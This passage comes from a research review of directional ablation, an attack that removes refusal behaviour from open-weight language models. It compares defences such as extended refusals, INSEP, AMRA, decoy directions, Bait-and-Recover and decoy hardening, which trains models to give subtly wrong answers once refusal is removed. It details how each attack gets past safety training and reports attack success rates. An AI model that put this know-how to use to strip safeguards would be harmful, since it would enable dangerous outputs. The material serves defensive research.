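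Abu Shairah and colleagues did not train a model on the same 4,289 prompts with ordinary short refusals, so their experiment does not show whether length matters. Extra refusal training can help by itself, as it did for Gemma 7B in the ReFAT tests. The gains here are larger than one would expect from extra training alone, but how much the longer format contributed is unknown.

Their explanation of why the method works is also incomplete. They measured the distance between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and argue that extended-refusal models keep refusing because the edit shrinks this distance less. The distance did shrink less in all three extended-refusal models. But on Llama 2 7B, the distance after the edit was 83.3 in the ordinary model, which refused 20.7% of the questions, and 61.0 in the extended-refusal model, which refused 92.7%. A larger distance evidently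 doesn't make a model refuse more, so something else must be contributing.

One possible explanation is timing. The usual estimate of the refusal direction uses activations from just before the answer starts. At that point, an ordinary model is about to refuse, but an extended-refusal model is about to write a neutral overview, much as it would for a harmless question. The decision to refuse may come several sentences later and leave little trace in the estimate. If so, extended-refusal training mostly hides refusal from the estimator instead of spreading it out, and an attack such as ARA, which doesn't estimate a direction, might work better against it.

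### More varied opening words

Another possibility is that the first word matters more than the length. Extended refusals start in many different ways because the first word depends on the topic. An overview of email spoofing, for example, begins with "Email". In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied how varied openings affect OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

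The argument starts with how a model learns to refuse. Training compares the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, p, with the correct token, and moves the final activation to make the correct token more likely. For a refusal that begins with token t, the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation is

g = Wp − w_t

where w_t is the output vector for token t and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Training moves the activation against the gradient, and so towards w_t. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful prompt gets a push towards the same vector, whatever the prompt is about. Thousands of such pushes could build up a single refusal direction.

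Labunets measures how concentrated a set of vectors is by the stable rank of the matrix whose rows are those vectors. The stable rank is the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries divided by the square of its largest singular value, which measures how much of the matrix lies along its strongest direction. It is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line and rises as they spread out. For the opening tokens themselves, the formula simplifies to 1 divided by the share of the most common token. The stable rank is then 1 if all refusals start with the same token, 2 if half do, and 16 if 16 openings are equally common.

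A small example shows why this affects the edit. If all harmless prompts are at (1, 1) and all harmful ones at (4, 1), every harmful prompt differs from the harmless average by (3, 0). The stable rank is 1, and removing r = (1, 0) sends both groups to (0, 1). If half of the harmful prompts are instead at (1, 4), the differences are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the stable rank is 2. The difference in means is then (1.5, 1.5), which gives r = (0.71, 0.71). Removing it sends the harmless prompts to (0, 0) but the harmful ones to (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). Each harmful prompt is still about 2.1 from the harmless ones, down from 3, so a later layer could still tell them apart.

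OLMo 2 1B was close to the first case, with stable ranks of about 1 to 3 on sets of 60 harmful prompts. Labunets then chose groups of 80 harmful prompts that the model already refused, varying the number of different opening tokens in each group from 1 to 16. Groups with more varied openings had higher stable ranks, and directional ablation removed slightly fewer of their refusals.

That comparison used different prompts for each group, so differences between the prompts could explain the result. In a more controlled experiment, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions, which kept baseline refusal similar. More varied openings again led to higher stable ranks, and directional ablation removed fewer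 refusals.

This is the best evidence that the wording of refusals can affect resistance without any attempt to defend the model. But it comes from one small model, and the controlled part trained that model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, not harmful requests. Labunets did not test removing several directions, the obvious response to a signal spread over several, and thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence. Neither Labunets nor Abu Shairah and colleagues compared short refusals with varied openings to long refusals with a shared opening, which would show whether length adds anything.

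### Safety material in pre-training

In their Safety Pretraining project, Maini and colleagues moved safety training into pre-training and published versions of SmolLM2 1.7B trained with different parts of their method. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) used these versions to test which parts still work after directional ablation.

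The six versions were:

- one pre-trained on the raw data
- one pre-trained only on text that a classifier rated safe
- one that added unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary material
- one with the rewritten text plus metatags, which label text as harmful or safe
- one with the rewritten text plus example refusals
- one that combined all of these

Agnihotri and colleagues added the standard SmolLM2, Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GLM-4 9B, bringing the total to ten models. They tested each model before and after the edit, giving 20 systems, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts per system.

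The combined version resisted the edit best, refusing most harmful prompts both before and after it. The version trained on rewritten text with metatags also lost few refusals, and adding example refusals to the rewritten text reduced the edit's effect. The raw-data version, the version trained only on safe text and the standard SmolLM2 all lost refusals. The version trained on rewritten text alone did too, even though it had refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the edit. A high initial refusal rate therefore did not predict resistance. Filtering alone didn't help much either, though a developer may filter pre-training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

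The paper concludes that training on refusals alone is especially fragile, but none of the six versions used refusals alone. The closest comparison is between the rewritten text with and without refusals, where adding refusals helped. The results do support the claim that combinations of safety material resisted this edit better than single types did.

The automated judges disagreed so much that the choice of judge could have changed the findings. Two people labelled all 20 systems' answers to ten of the prompts and agreed on 195 of the 200 answers. The correlation with their counts was about 0.98 for ChatGPT-5, 0.79 for GLM-4 and 0.75 for a search for typical refusal phrases, which tended to count disclaimers in otherwise helpful answers as refusals. The correlation for gpt-oss was negative. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore used ChatGPT-5 for the main results.

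They also found that GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 lost refusals after the edit, while Qwen3 14B lost none. Qwen2.5 had been easy to edit, as the table above shows for two of its smaller models, so Qwen3 14B appears to resist an edit that worked on its predecessor.

But there are good reasons to doubt that this result reveals much about Qwen3. The edit changed activations while the model ran, not the weights, and the formula that Agnihotri and colleagues give acts on a chosen layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* describes an OLMo 3 model that kept refusing when its refusal direction was removed from the activations at a single layer, but stopped when the same direction was removed from the weights. Arditi and colleagues' proof that the two methods are equivalent covers removal throughout the network, not at a single layer.

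Their estimate of the direction is a bigger concern. As the paper describes it, they subtracted each group's own average from its activations, pooled the results and took the direction of greatest variation. But subtracting each group's average removes the difference between the averages, which is what the usual estimate measures. If every harmful prompt were at (4, 1) and every harmless one at (1, 1), all of them would end up at (0, 0), leaving no direction to find. Real activations vary within each group, so the method still returns a direction, and it did suppress refusals in several models. But it may have found a poor direction for Qwen3. Likewise, any SmolLM2 version that seemed to resist may have done so only because the estimate failed.

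### How a model could become resistant by accident

A developer could adopt any of these kinds of data without having heard of directional ablation. Safety material in pre-training is meant to make models safer in general. Varied refusals sound less mechanical, and refusals that give a reason are more useful. Joad and colleagues also cite Kim and Kim's finding that training models on the reasons for refusing, instead of stock phrases, made them refuse fewer harmless requests while remaining safe. A company trying to reduce over-refusal could therefore end up with something close to the extended-refusal recipe.

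That makes it hard to infer a defence from how a model behaves. Two companies could train on the same data, one to resist ablation and the other to make its model sound friendlier, and both models would respond to ablation in the same way. Under the definition used here, only the first company's model would have a built-in defence.

Not all safety training has this side effect. Young cites Lan and colleagues, who found that adversarial safety training of a 7B model moved its refusal representation to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional. A model's answers also may not show how varied its training data was. In Labunets's experiments, the refusals in a public safety dataset had much more varied openings than those OLMo 2 1B wrote.

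Young suggests that varied refusal openings may be one reason Olmo 3.1 32B kept more refusals than its predecessor under direction-based methods, but did not measure stable rank in either model. This explanation is unusually easy to check because Ai2 publishes the fine-tuning data for both models, so anyone could count the different ways the refusals begin. When a company keeps its data private, outsiders have to rely on what it says about how and why it trained the model.

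## Hiding or falsifying the refusal direction

Every direction-based edit depends on an accurate measurement of the refusal direction. Extended refusals may resist ablation because they happen to distort that measurement. Four defences published in the second half of 2026 distort it deliberately. INSEP pulls the harmful and harmless groups of activations together. AMRA replaces the refusal signal with random vectors, and DDO adds a larger false signal alongside the real one. Bait-and-Recover cancels the signal in one layer and restores it in the next. Another method, decoy hardening, trains the model to answer falsely once someone has removed refusal, rather than protecting refusal itself.

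### Pulling the two groups together

INSEP comes from an AI research group at JPMorgan Chase. Brugere and colleagues start from a measure of how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts. For each prompt, take the activation's component along the direction, p = r·h. The separability is then

d = (mean of p on harmful prompts − mean of p on harmless prompts)² / (variance of p on harmful prompts + variance of p on harmless prompts)

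If the means are 6 apart and both variances are 1, then d = 36/2 = 18 and the groups hardly overlap. If training reduces that distance to 1, d falls to 1/2 = 0.5 and the groups overlap heavily.

A model can lower d by spreading each group out. For example, means 6 apart with variances of 36 also give 0.5. Shrinking all the activations doesn't lower d, because dividing them by 10 divides both the top and bottom of the fraction by 100. Over four training runs on Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP reduced the average gap between the means from 2.13 to 0.09 and raised the standard deviation from 0.39 to 1.33.

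Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts at random.
2. From each group, pick the 64 prompts that make the two groups easiest to tell apart.
3. Recompute r from those prompts and adjust the model to lower d.

The second step is the adversarial part. With random prompts, the model might mix up the typical cases and leave a pocket of prompts from which an attacker could still estimate a good direction. To find such pockets, INSEP rescales the activations so that they spread equally in all directions, finds the axis along which harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless average, and sorts both groups along it. The best 64 in each group are always neighbours in this order. That leaves only 65 × 65 = 4,225 combinations to check, instead of about 10³⁷ possible subsets per group. On Qwen2.5 7B, choosing prompts and layers at random roughly doubled the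 harm score after directional ablation, from 0.052 to 0.110. (The score is a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how far the model complied with harmful requests.)

The adjustments go into a low-rank adapter, which adds a correction BA to a weight matrix W. B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so the correction can change the output in at most 32 directions. A developer would have to merge the correction into W before release, since anyone could remove a separate adapter.

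Lowering d alone would be easy and useless. The model could stop distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts, and would then have to refuse both or neither. Existing methods of concept erasure have this problem. One of them, LEACE, provably stops every linear classifier from detecting a chosen concept, and Brugere and colleagues argue that using it on refusal would delete the refusals too. They therefore add three terms to the loss:

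L = λ_d · d/d₀ + λ_r · R + λ_c · C + λ_p · P

Here d₀ is the separability before training and the λs are weights. R is low when the model still gives its original refusals to harmful prompts, C when it still gives its original answers to harmless ones, and P when it still refuses under prefilling. When the team left out C, only about 59% of answers were coherent. The aim is something like the earlier two-dimensional example, where the groups' averages matched but a later layer could still separate them.

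The measurements fit that description. On Llama 3.2 1B, the chance that a random harmful prompt lies further along the estimated direction than a random harmless one fell from 99.7% to 48.8%, which is about chance level. But a different direction, calculated from the activations' spread as well as their averages, still ranked such pairs correctly 99.9% of the time.

The obvious response is to remove the surviving direction instead. When Brugere and colleagues tried this, the harm score was 0.036, compared with 0.032 for removing the usual direction. On the undefended model, the scores were 0.395 and 0.540, respectively. They suggest that the surviving direction reflects what a prompt is about rather than whether to refuse it, because it separates the groups even at the model's first layer.

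Only part of INSEP's protection comes from lowering d. On Qwen2.5 7B, directional ablation gave a harm score of 0.801 without a defence and 0.052 with INSEP. With INSEP's separability term removed and prompts and layers chosen at random, the score was 0.430. So about half of the improvement came from the remaining terms, which amount to extra training in when to refuse and when to answer.

Most of the attack prompts came from the same public collections as INSEP's training prompts, which could have made the defence look stronger than it was. However, on prompts from a separate collection, the defended model had a harm score of 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. A more thorough search for a direction raised the worst-case score on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.328, compared with 0.795 without a defence. A version of INSEP trained to resist that search lowered it to 0.133. Brugere and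 colleagues did not test attackers who optimise a new direction on the defended model.

### Replacing refusal activations with random aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, describes AMRA, which disguises the refusal signal with matrix algebra and no fine-tuning. It first identifies the layers where removing the refusal direction affects refusal. For each matrix in those layers that writes to the residual stream, it finds the main directions in which outputs on harmful and harmless prompts differ. It then replaces each of these directions with a random vector, the alias. With one direction r and one alias a, the new matrix is

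W′ = W − rrᵀW + arᵀW

The first two terms are directional ablation, and the third adds the removed amount back along a. If r = (1, 0, 0), a = (0, 0, 1) and the old output was (3, 2, 0), the new output is (0, 2, 3).

Later layers would not respond to this with a refusal, because they read the signal from the first coordinate. AMRA therefore corrects every later matrix that reads from the stream. Truong runs the same prompts through the model with and without the aliases, then calculates the low-rank correction to each matrix that brings its output on the new input closest to its old output. In the example, a matrix that used to read 3 from the first coordinate now reads 3 from the third.

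This disguise may not work, because a new measurement would find the alias. If harmless prompts gave (0, 2, 0) before the change, they still do, so the two groups now differ by (0, 0, 3). In a full model, the protection presumably comes from giving each matrix its own random aliases, so that no single direction matches them all.

Truong measured the direction again after applying AMRA and reports the results as a refusal score, which can be negative and is not a percentage. After directional ablation, Llama 3 8B scored 5.69 without AMRA and 7.85 with it, a gain of 2.16 points. Gemma 2 9B scored −16.01 without AMRA and −1.31 with it, a gain of 14.70 points.

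AMRA helped Gemma more than Llama, but Gemma still lost more points to ablation. Llama scored about 10 before the edit, with or without AMRA. Ablation lowered its score by 4.3 points without the defence and 2.4 with it. Gemma scored about 7 before the edit and lost 23.1 points without AMRA and 8.5 with it. AMRA prevented a larger share of the loss on Gemma, but the edited model still had a negative score. These scores don't measure how many harmful requests the edited models would answer.

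The loss of utility differed just as much. Llama lost 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 0.35 on MMLU. Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 56.2% to 33.6% and its MMLU score from 74.1% to 69.3%. Truong attributes the difference to the heavier edit that an automated search selected for Gemma, with four aliases per matrix instead of one. A conference version, Truong's *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, reports the same gains but identifies the Llama model as 3.1 8B, so it is uncertain which of the two Llama models the figures describe.

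### Planting a larger false signal

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) leaves the refusal signal where it is and adds a louder one. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, use the model's own neurons for this. A neuron in a transformer layer measures its input along certain directions and writes a vector to the residual stream, scaled by the result. DDO picks neurons that contribute little and rewires them to measure the refusal direction r and write along a decoy direction u at right angles to it. If a is the input's component along r, the neuron writes

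s · βa² · σ(βa) · u

where s and β set the strength and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. When a is negative the neuron writes little, and when a is large and positive it writes roughly sβa². With s = β = 1, an input with a = 1 produces a decoy of 0.7, and one with a = 4 produces 15.7.

Suppose harmful prompts have a = 4 and harmless ones have a = 1. The real gap along r is 3 and the gap along u is 15, so the difference in means is (3, 15). The attacker's estimate is then (0.20, 0.98), which is nearly all decoy. After the edit, a matrix that used to write a refusal signal of (1, 0) writes (0.96, −0.19), so most of the signal remains. The edit always makes the two averages equal at the point of measurement, but later layers can write the refusal signal again, and the edit barely changes what they write. This may be why DDO works best with the decoys at or before the layers that control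 refusal.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much the attacker's direction can overlap with the real one. For a single estimated direction,

overlap ≤ (length of the refusal part of the difference in means) / (length of the whole difference)

In the example, this is 3/15.3, or about 0.2. Misleading an attacker who removes several directions takes several decoys, which must share a fixed total budget B. If k decoys are equally strong, each has a strength of B/√k, so each of four decoys is half as strong as a single one. The experiments showed the same trade-off. Using four groups of decoy neurons instead of one raised attack success from 10% to 27% when the attacker removed one direction, but lowered it from 5% to 2% when the attacker removed 16.

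DDO finds the decoy directions by gradient descent with the model's original weights frozen. One part of its loss simulates the attack on the current version of the model and penalises any change the attack makes to the output. The other parts preserve refusals and harmless answers, and make the model refuse from its first word. Without that last part, the model tended to begin by agreeing and then refuse mid-sentence. A run needs 256 prompts and takes about two minutes on one A100. The decoys have to be optimised, since random ones lowered attack success on Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%, while optimised ones lowered it to 1.8%.

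DDO was less effective against an automated tool that tries many weight edits and keeps the most successful one. The tool succeeded on 88.7% of prompts against the undefended Llama 3 8B and 18% against the version with DDO. This is still a large reduction, but 18% is ten times the rate under the standard attack. DDO also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.1% to 66.8%, and the share of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts it answered from 94.8% to 91.6%.

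On five other models, from the Yi, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and GLM-4 families, DDO lowered attack success under standard ablation from 66–91% to 0–8%. Muhamed and colleagues' main results for the automated tool cover only Llama.

DDO was also tested against an attacker who knows about it and adapts to it. Worst-case attack success on Llama rose to 65%, compared with 58% for the best trained defence tested. The decoy may therefore not remain effective once attackers know it is there.

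Muhamed and colleagues attribute DDO's advantage over simpler edits to its nonlinear response. The linear defences they tested did badly once the attacker measured the refusal direction again. Rotating the direction, for example, left attack success at 68%. AMRA's rewriting is also linear, so it may have the same weakness.

### Cancelling the signal and restoring it

Attackers usually read the residual stream between layers, but the refusal signal has to be correct only where the model uses it. *Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) exploits this by adding a pair of low-rank adapters to neighbouring layers. When the bait adapter detects a harmful prompt, it writes against the refusal direction, which hides the signal from anyone reading the stream at that point. It also writes a side signal at right angles to the refusal direction. The recovery adapter in the next layer then repairs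 the stream.

Training lowers a measure much like INSEP's d, except that it counts differences in every direction:

F = (distance between the two means)² / (total variance of harmful activations + total variance of harmless activations)

It also penalises any difference between the repaired stream and the original model's. The two goals conflict, because the easiest way to keep the stream unchanged is to shrink the bait to nothing. Gao and colleagues avoid this by using the repair loss to update only the recovery adapters, while the bait adapters learn only from F and a term that keeps the bait strong. They train alternate layers in two passes to cover a whole band, then merge the adapters into the weights, so the result loads like any other model.

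They tested four models with an automated search of 200 candidate edits. The score was the lowest refusal rate, out of 100 harmful prompts, that the search could reach within a set limit on KL divergence, measured on harmless prompts. The table shows the results without and with the defence:

| Model | KL up to 0.05 | KL up to 0.10 | KL up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 97% → 78% | 46% → 78% | 5% → 60% |
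| Qwen3 8B | 36% → 67% | 11% → 60% | 8% → 33% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17% → 84% | 5% → 67% | 2% → 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% → 82% | 3% → 82% | 0% → 59% |

At a limit of 0.10, which Gao and colleagues treat as the main test, the average rose from 16.25% to 71.75%. At the tighter limit, the defence made Qwen3 4B easier to attack. The search barely found a useful edit for the undefended model, which kept 97% of its refusals, but found one that brought the defended model down to 78%. When the attacker could tolerate more damage, Qwen3 8B was the weakest case, with refusal falling to 33%.

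General ability changed little, except that instruction-following fell 3.9 points on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma. The attack results count only refusals, and Young notes that tools of this kind usually count them by matching phrases, which can give a different result from a judge that reads the whole answer. Gao and colleagues tested only the usual difference-in-means estimator, so an attacker using another estimator might avoid the false direction.

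### Conceding refusal and falsifying the answers

Decoy hardening, as Young calls it, is meant to work after an attacker has removed refusal. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trains the model so that, once refusal is removed, it gives fluent answers that contain critical errors. The unedited model should still refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones properly. Russinovich compares the idea to honeypots, fake systems that security teams leave for intruders to find.

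The method borrows the simulated attack from adversarial refusal training but uses a different target. Its opening stage minimises

L = −log p(false answer | hazardous prompt, direction removed) − log p(refusal | hazardous prompt) + 2 · KL(trained ‖ original)

with the KL divergence computed on harmless prompts. To make the false answers, Russinovich starts from what an edited copy of the original model would say and changes one critical detail, leaving the tone and format alone. After this stage the model still gives many usable answers. A further stage samples its answers under the simulated edit, has a judge check them for fatal errors, and trains the model to prefer the flawed ones.

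A side experiment shows that training can make a behaviour depend on whether the model has been edited. Russinovich trained copies of Qwen3 14B to print a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. Copies trained with the simulated edit switched on printed the phrase in 0.55% of responses before a real edit and 99.98% afterwards. Copies trained normally printed it in 78.31% of responses before the edit and 0.14% afterwards.

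Seven of the eight models passed the criteria Russinovich set in advance. After the edit, between 51% and 90% of their answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests contained an error that, in the judge's view, would make the procedure fail. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after a similar edit. The smallest gain was on gpt-oss-20b, whose answers were already wrong 45% of the time without the defence. Qwen3.5 9B did not pass, with fatal errors in only 20% of its answers.

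The errors are not visibly marked, and Russinovich argues that a source that is often wrong is of little use when acting on an answer takes substantial resources. But more persistent attempts at extraction recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the tested prompts on Qwen3 14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5 27B. A procedure that doesn't work may still be dangerous, and Russinovich concludes that real deployment would need stricter control over what the false answers contain.

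Decoy hardening also complicates testing. Every defended model that Russinovich evaluated lost most of its refusals after the edit, so someone who only counted refusals would conclude that the model had no defence. To detect this kind of defence, a tester has to check whether the answers are correct.

### Training, editing and the original weights

Researchers can apply all five methods to a finished chat model. INSEP, Bait-and-Recover and decoy hardening train adapters, keeping the original weights fixed until the adapters are merged into them. AMRA instead edits the model using corrections calculated directly from recorded activations. Muhamed and colleagues call DDO a post-hoc edit because it needs no fine-tuning of the base model, but it uses gradient descent to find the decoys. AMRA and DDO also need a search for good settings on each new model.

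A defence does little if the undefended weights are public, because an attacker can edit those instead. Truong therefore recommends applying AMRA before a model's first release. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the original, and Russinovich states that a public original would void the defence. The experiments used already public models as stand-ins for unreleased ones.

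### Attacks that estimate no direction

INSEP, AMRA, DDO and Bait-and-Recover all interfere with estimating the refusal direction. ARA never makes that estimate, and Young points out that such defences may lose value as a result. ARA adjusts weight matrices so that their outputs on harmful prompts become more like their outputs on harmless ones, while keeping the harmless outputs fixed. A model that refuses one group of prompts and answers the other must process them differently somewhere, and an optimiser can try to reduce that difference without first estimating a direction.

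It is unknown how large the loss would be. Young tested ARA only on ordinary releases, not on models with any of these defences. A decoy might still divert some of the optimisation, because it adds another large difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

Harmful fine-tuning, which like ARA estimates no direction, gives some indication of how INSEP would do against ARA. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main benchmark but report a small test on Llama 3.2 1B. After 100 steps, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it, so the defence made almost no difference. INSEP might do better against ARA than this result suggests, because fine-tuning trains on harmful answers and is a stronger attack in that respect.

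Decoy hardening is a partial exception because it doesn't depend on keeping the refusal direction hidden. Russinovich used reinforcement learning to remove refusal from the defended Qwen3 14B, rewarding compliance but not accuracy. Refusal disappeared, but between 53% and 63% of answers to prompts outside the training set still had fatal errors, compared with 7% to 8% for the undefended model after the same training. The false answers were detailed and on topic, so the reward didn't train the model to correct them.

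## How the published defences compare under the same attacks

The teams' results for their own defences are hard to compare because they used different prompts, judges and versions of the attack. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier papers on ablation defences and found that none tested more than one attack of this kind, more than four rival defences or more than five models. They therefore ran the same tests on INSEP and six other defences.

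### The INSEP benchmark

Three of the six rival defences target directional ablation. ReFAT and ART train the model to withstand it, and AMRA disguises the refusal signal. The other three have different purposes. Representation rerouting (RR), also known as circuit breakers, diverts the activations that lead to harmful answers. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model while an adversary disturbs its activations. Booster defends against harmful fine-tuning.

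Each defended model faced five attacks:

- standard directional ablation
- affine concept editing, which removes the same direction but adds an offset
- an edit that removes several directions, each fitted to a different cluster of harmful prompts
- an automated tool that searches for the most effective edit
- prefilling, which leaves the weights alone

The eight models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families. Because chance affects both training and attacks, Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times on each model and ran the first three attacks three times on each trained version. They took one measurement per trained version for the search tool and one for prefilling. This gave 33 harm measurements (3 × 3 × 3 + 2 × 3) for each defence on each model.

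The classifier that scores harm also rates gibberish as harmless, so the benchmark combines harm with other measures:

composite = (1 − H) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / MMLU of the undefended model)

H is the average harm score over the five attacks. Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Over-refusal is measured on harmless prompts, many of which look dangerous. Because the formula takes the lowest of the three quality measures, a low refusal rate can't offset incoherent answers.

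On Qwen2.5 7B, AMRA had an average harm score of 0.063, slightly better than INSEP's 0.075. But only 52.7% of AMRA's answers addressed the question, and it kept 84.8% of the original MMLU score. Its composite score is about (1 − 0.063) × 0.527 × 0.848 = 0.42, less than half of INSEP's.

The table gives the main results. The worst-case column replaces the average harm score with the highest of the five.

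| Defence | Composite, Qwen2.5 7B | Composite, eight models | Worst-case composite, eight models | Average harm, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.083 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.352 |
| Booster | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.377 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.471 | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.499 |
| RR | 0.459 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.308 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.416 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.162 |
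| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.586 |

INSEP had the highest composite score on all eight models. RR came second on average, although it wasn't designed to resist ablation and made almost no difference on either Qwen model. Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on some models, from two for ART and LAT to five for ReFAT.

ReFAT scored badly because its models gave more harmful answers. On Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered harm under standard ablation only from 0.801 to 0.734, and harm under prefilling rose from 0.101 to 0.528. Yu and colleagues had reported much larger reductions on other models.

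### Low harm from broken models

On six of the eight models, at least one rival defence had a lower harm score than INSEP, but according to Brugere and colleagues, the rival had damaged the model every time. For example, LAT lowered the harm score to 0.003 on Llama 3.2 1B, but the model refused 87% of harmless prompts. AMRA reached 0.007 on Gemma 2 2B, but only 17% of answers addressed the question. RR reached 0.011 on Mistral 7B, but 38% of answers were incoherent.

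ART's failure on Llama 3.2 1B was less obvious. The model's answers were almost always coherent, but a third were evasive, often claiming not to understand the question. In a sample of 500 harmful prompts, Brugere and colleagues found 163 such replies that a search for refusal phrases had counted as compliance. They followed up on each by telling the model to continue or by repeating the request. None of the follow-ups drew a harmful answer, and 159 got the same reply word for word. The model avoided helping with these requests only because it had lost some of its general ability to answer questions.

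INSEP had costs too. On Phi-4, over-refusal rose from about 10% to 22%.

### Average and worst-case harm

The worst case matters as well as the average over the five attacks, because someone who wants a model without refusals needs only one attack that works. In the worst case, INSEP's composite across the eight models fell by 7%, while LAT's fell by 58%. LAT had the lowest harm of the seven defences under prefilling (0.003) but the second highest under standard ablation (0.436), so a paper that tried only one of these attacks could have rated it either excellent or nearly useless.

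Brugere and colleagues also searched for better settings for five of the defences on Qwen2.5 7B, training 100 versions of each. The best version of RR had a composite score of 0.763, up from 0.459. Four of its five harm scores were about 0.03 or lower, but the fifth, under standard ablation, was 0.824, slightly higher than the undefended model's. If the composite used that score instead of the average of the five, it would be about 0.16. The search measured harm only under affine concept editing and prefilling, so it missed this weakness.

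Mistral 7B was the hardest model for INSEP, with harm scores between 0.23 and 0.37. RR had a better worst-case composite score on that model, 0.581 against INSEP's 0.559, although its answers were incoherent.

### How far to trust the ranking

Brugere and colleagues compared their own method with ReFAT, ART and AMRA, which they had to rebuild from the papers because no code was public. This may have hurt ART's results most. They trained ART through a low-rank adapter, for which they say the published learning rate (the size of each training step) is too low. They raised the rate on two models but kept the published one on the other six.

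On Qwen2.5 7B, the search for better settings raised AMRA's composite score to 0.743 and ART's to 0.730. INSEP scored 0.864 with its default settings, so poor tuning of AMRA and ART doesn't explain its whole lead over them, at least on that model.

The ranking has the same limits as INSEP's own tests. The attack prompts overlapped with INSEP's training data, and no attacker optimised a new direction against the finished model.

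The benchmark also leaves out several strong candidates, including DeepRefusal, extended refusals and Fail-Closed Alignment. DDO and Bait-and-Recover appeared too late to be included. The team released none of the defended weights, so outsiders can't attack the same INSEP models. Most of the eight models date from 2024, and by November 2026 Young was testing Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3.8, all with around 30 billion parameters. INSEP is probably better than these six defences on small models under these attacks, but it's unknown how it compares with Fail-Closed Alignment or whether it works on a current large model.

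### Safeguards against harmful fine-tuning

Safeguards against harmful fine-tuning do not reliably stop directional ablation, as Kuo and colleagues found with TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still prefers refusals afterwards. SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Part of its loss is

cos(∇L_harmful, ∇L_harmless)

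where the two gradients show how the weights would have to change to affect the loss on harmful and harmless answers. If the cosine is −1, the gradients point in opposite directions, and any small step that makes harmful answers more likely makes ordinary answers worse. Directional ablation doesn't follow either gradient, so it need not trigger this damage.

The table shows the share of prompts from three benchmarks that drew harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

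| Benchmark | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

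In summary, Kuo and colleagues report that the attacks raised the share of prompts that got harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, with smaller models included. The 16% was for a 1-billion-parameter Llama with TAR, and the 96% was for SEAM on AdvBench. The "below 10%" figure doesn't hold for TAR on HarmBench, where the share was already 29% before any attack.

TAR resisted ablation much better than SEAM, but it also damaged the model more. Llama's MMLU score was 68.0% without a safeguard, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Some of TAR's resistance may therefore come from this damage, since similar damage made LAT and AMRA look safe in the INSEP benchmark.

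Young cites much worse results from the same paper, reporting that ablation still succeeded on 79% to 98% of prompts against fine-tuning defences, compared with 99% for the undefended model. These numbers come from the Llama experiment in which Kuo and colleagues also tested ART. The experiment included three more fine-tuning defences, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster. Against TAR, ablation succeeded on 83% of prompts.

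The same paper reports TAR's rate on BeaverTails prompts as both 26% and 83%. The second experiment used a different judge and a separate set of prompts from that collection. These changes raised the rate by 14 points for the undefended model, from 85% to 99%, but by 57 points for TAR. Kuo and colleagues describe both set-ups but don't discuss the gap. Their HarmBench results contain a similar discrepancy, with TAR's rate under what they describe as the same full attack given as 33% in one table and 77% in another. Their broader conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because ablation often got past these safeguards in both experiments. But how well TAR appears to resist ablation depends heavily on which figure is cited.

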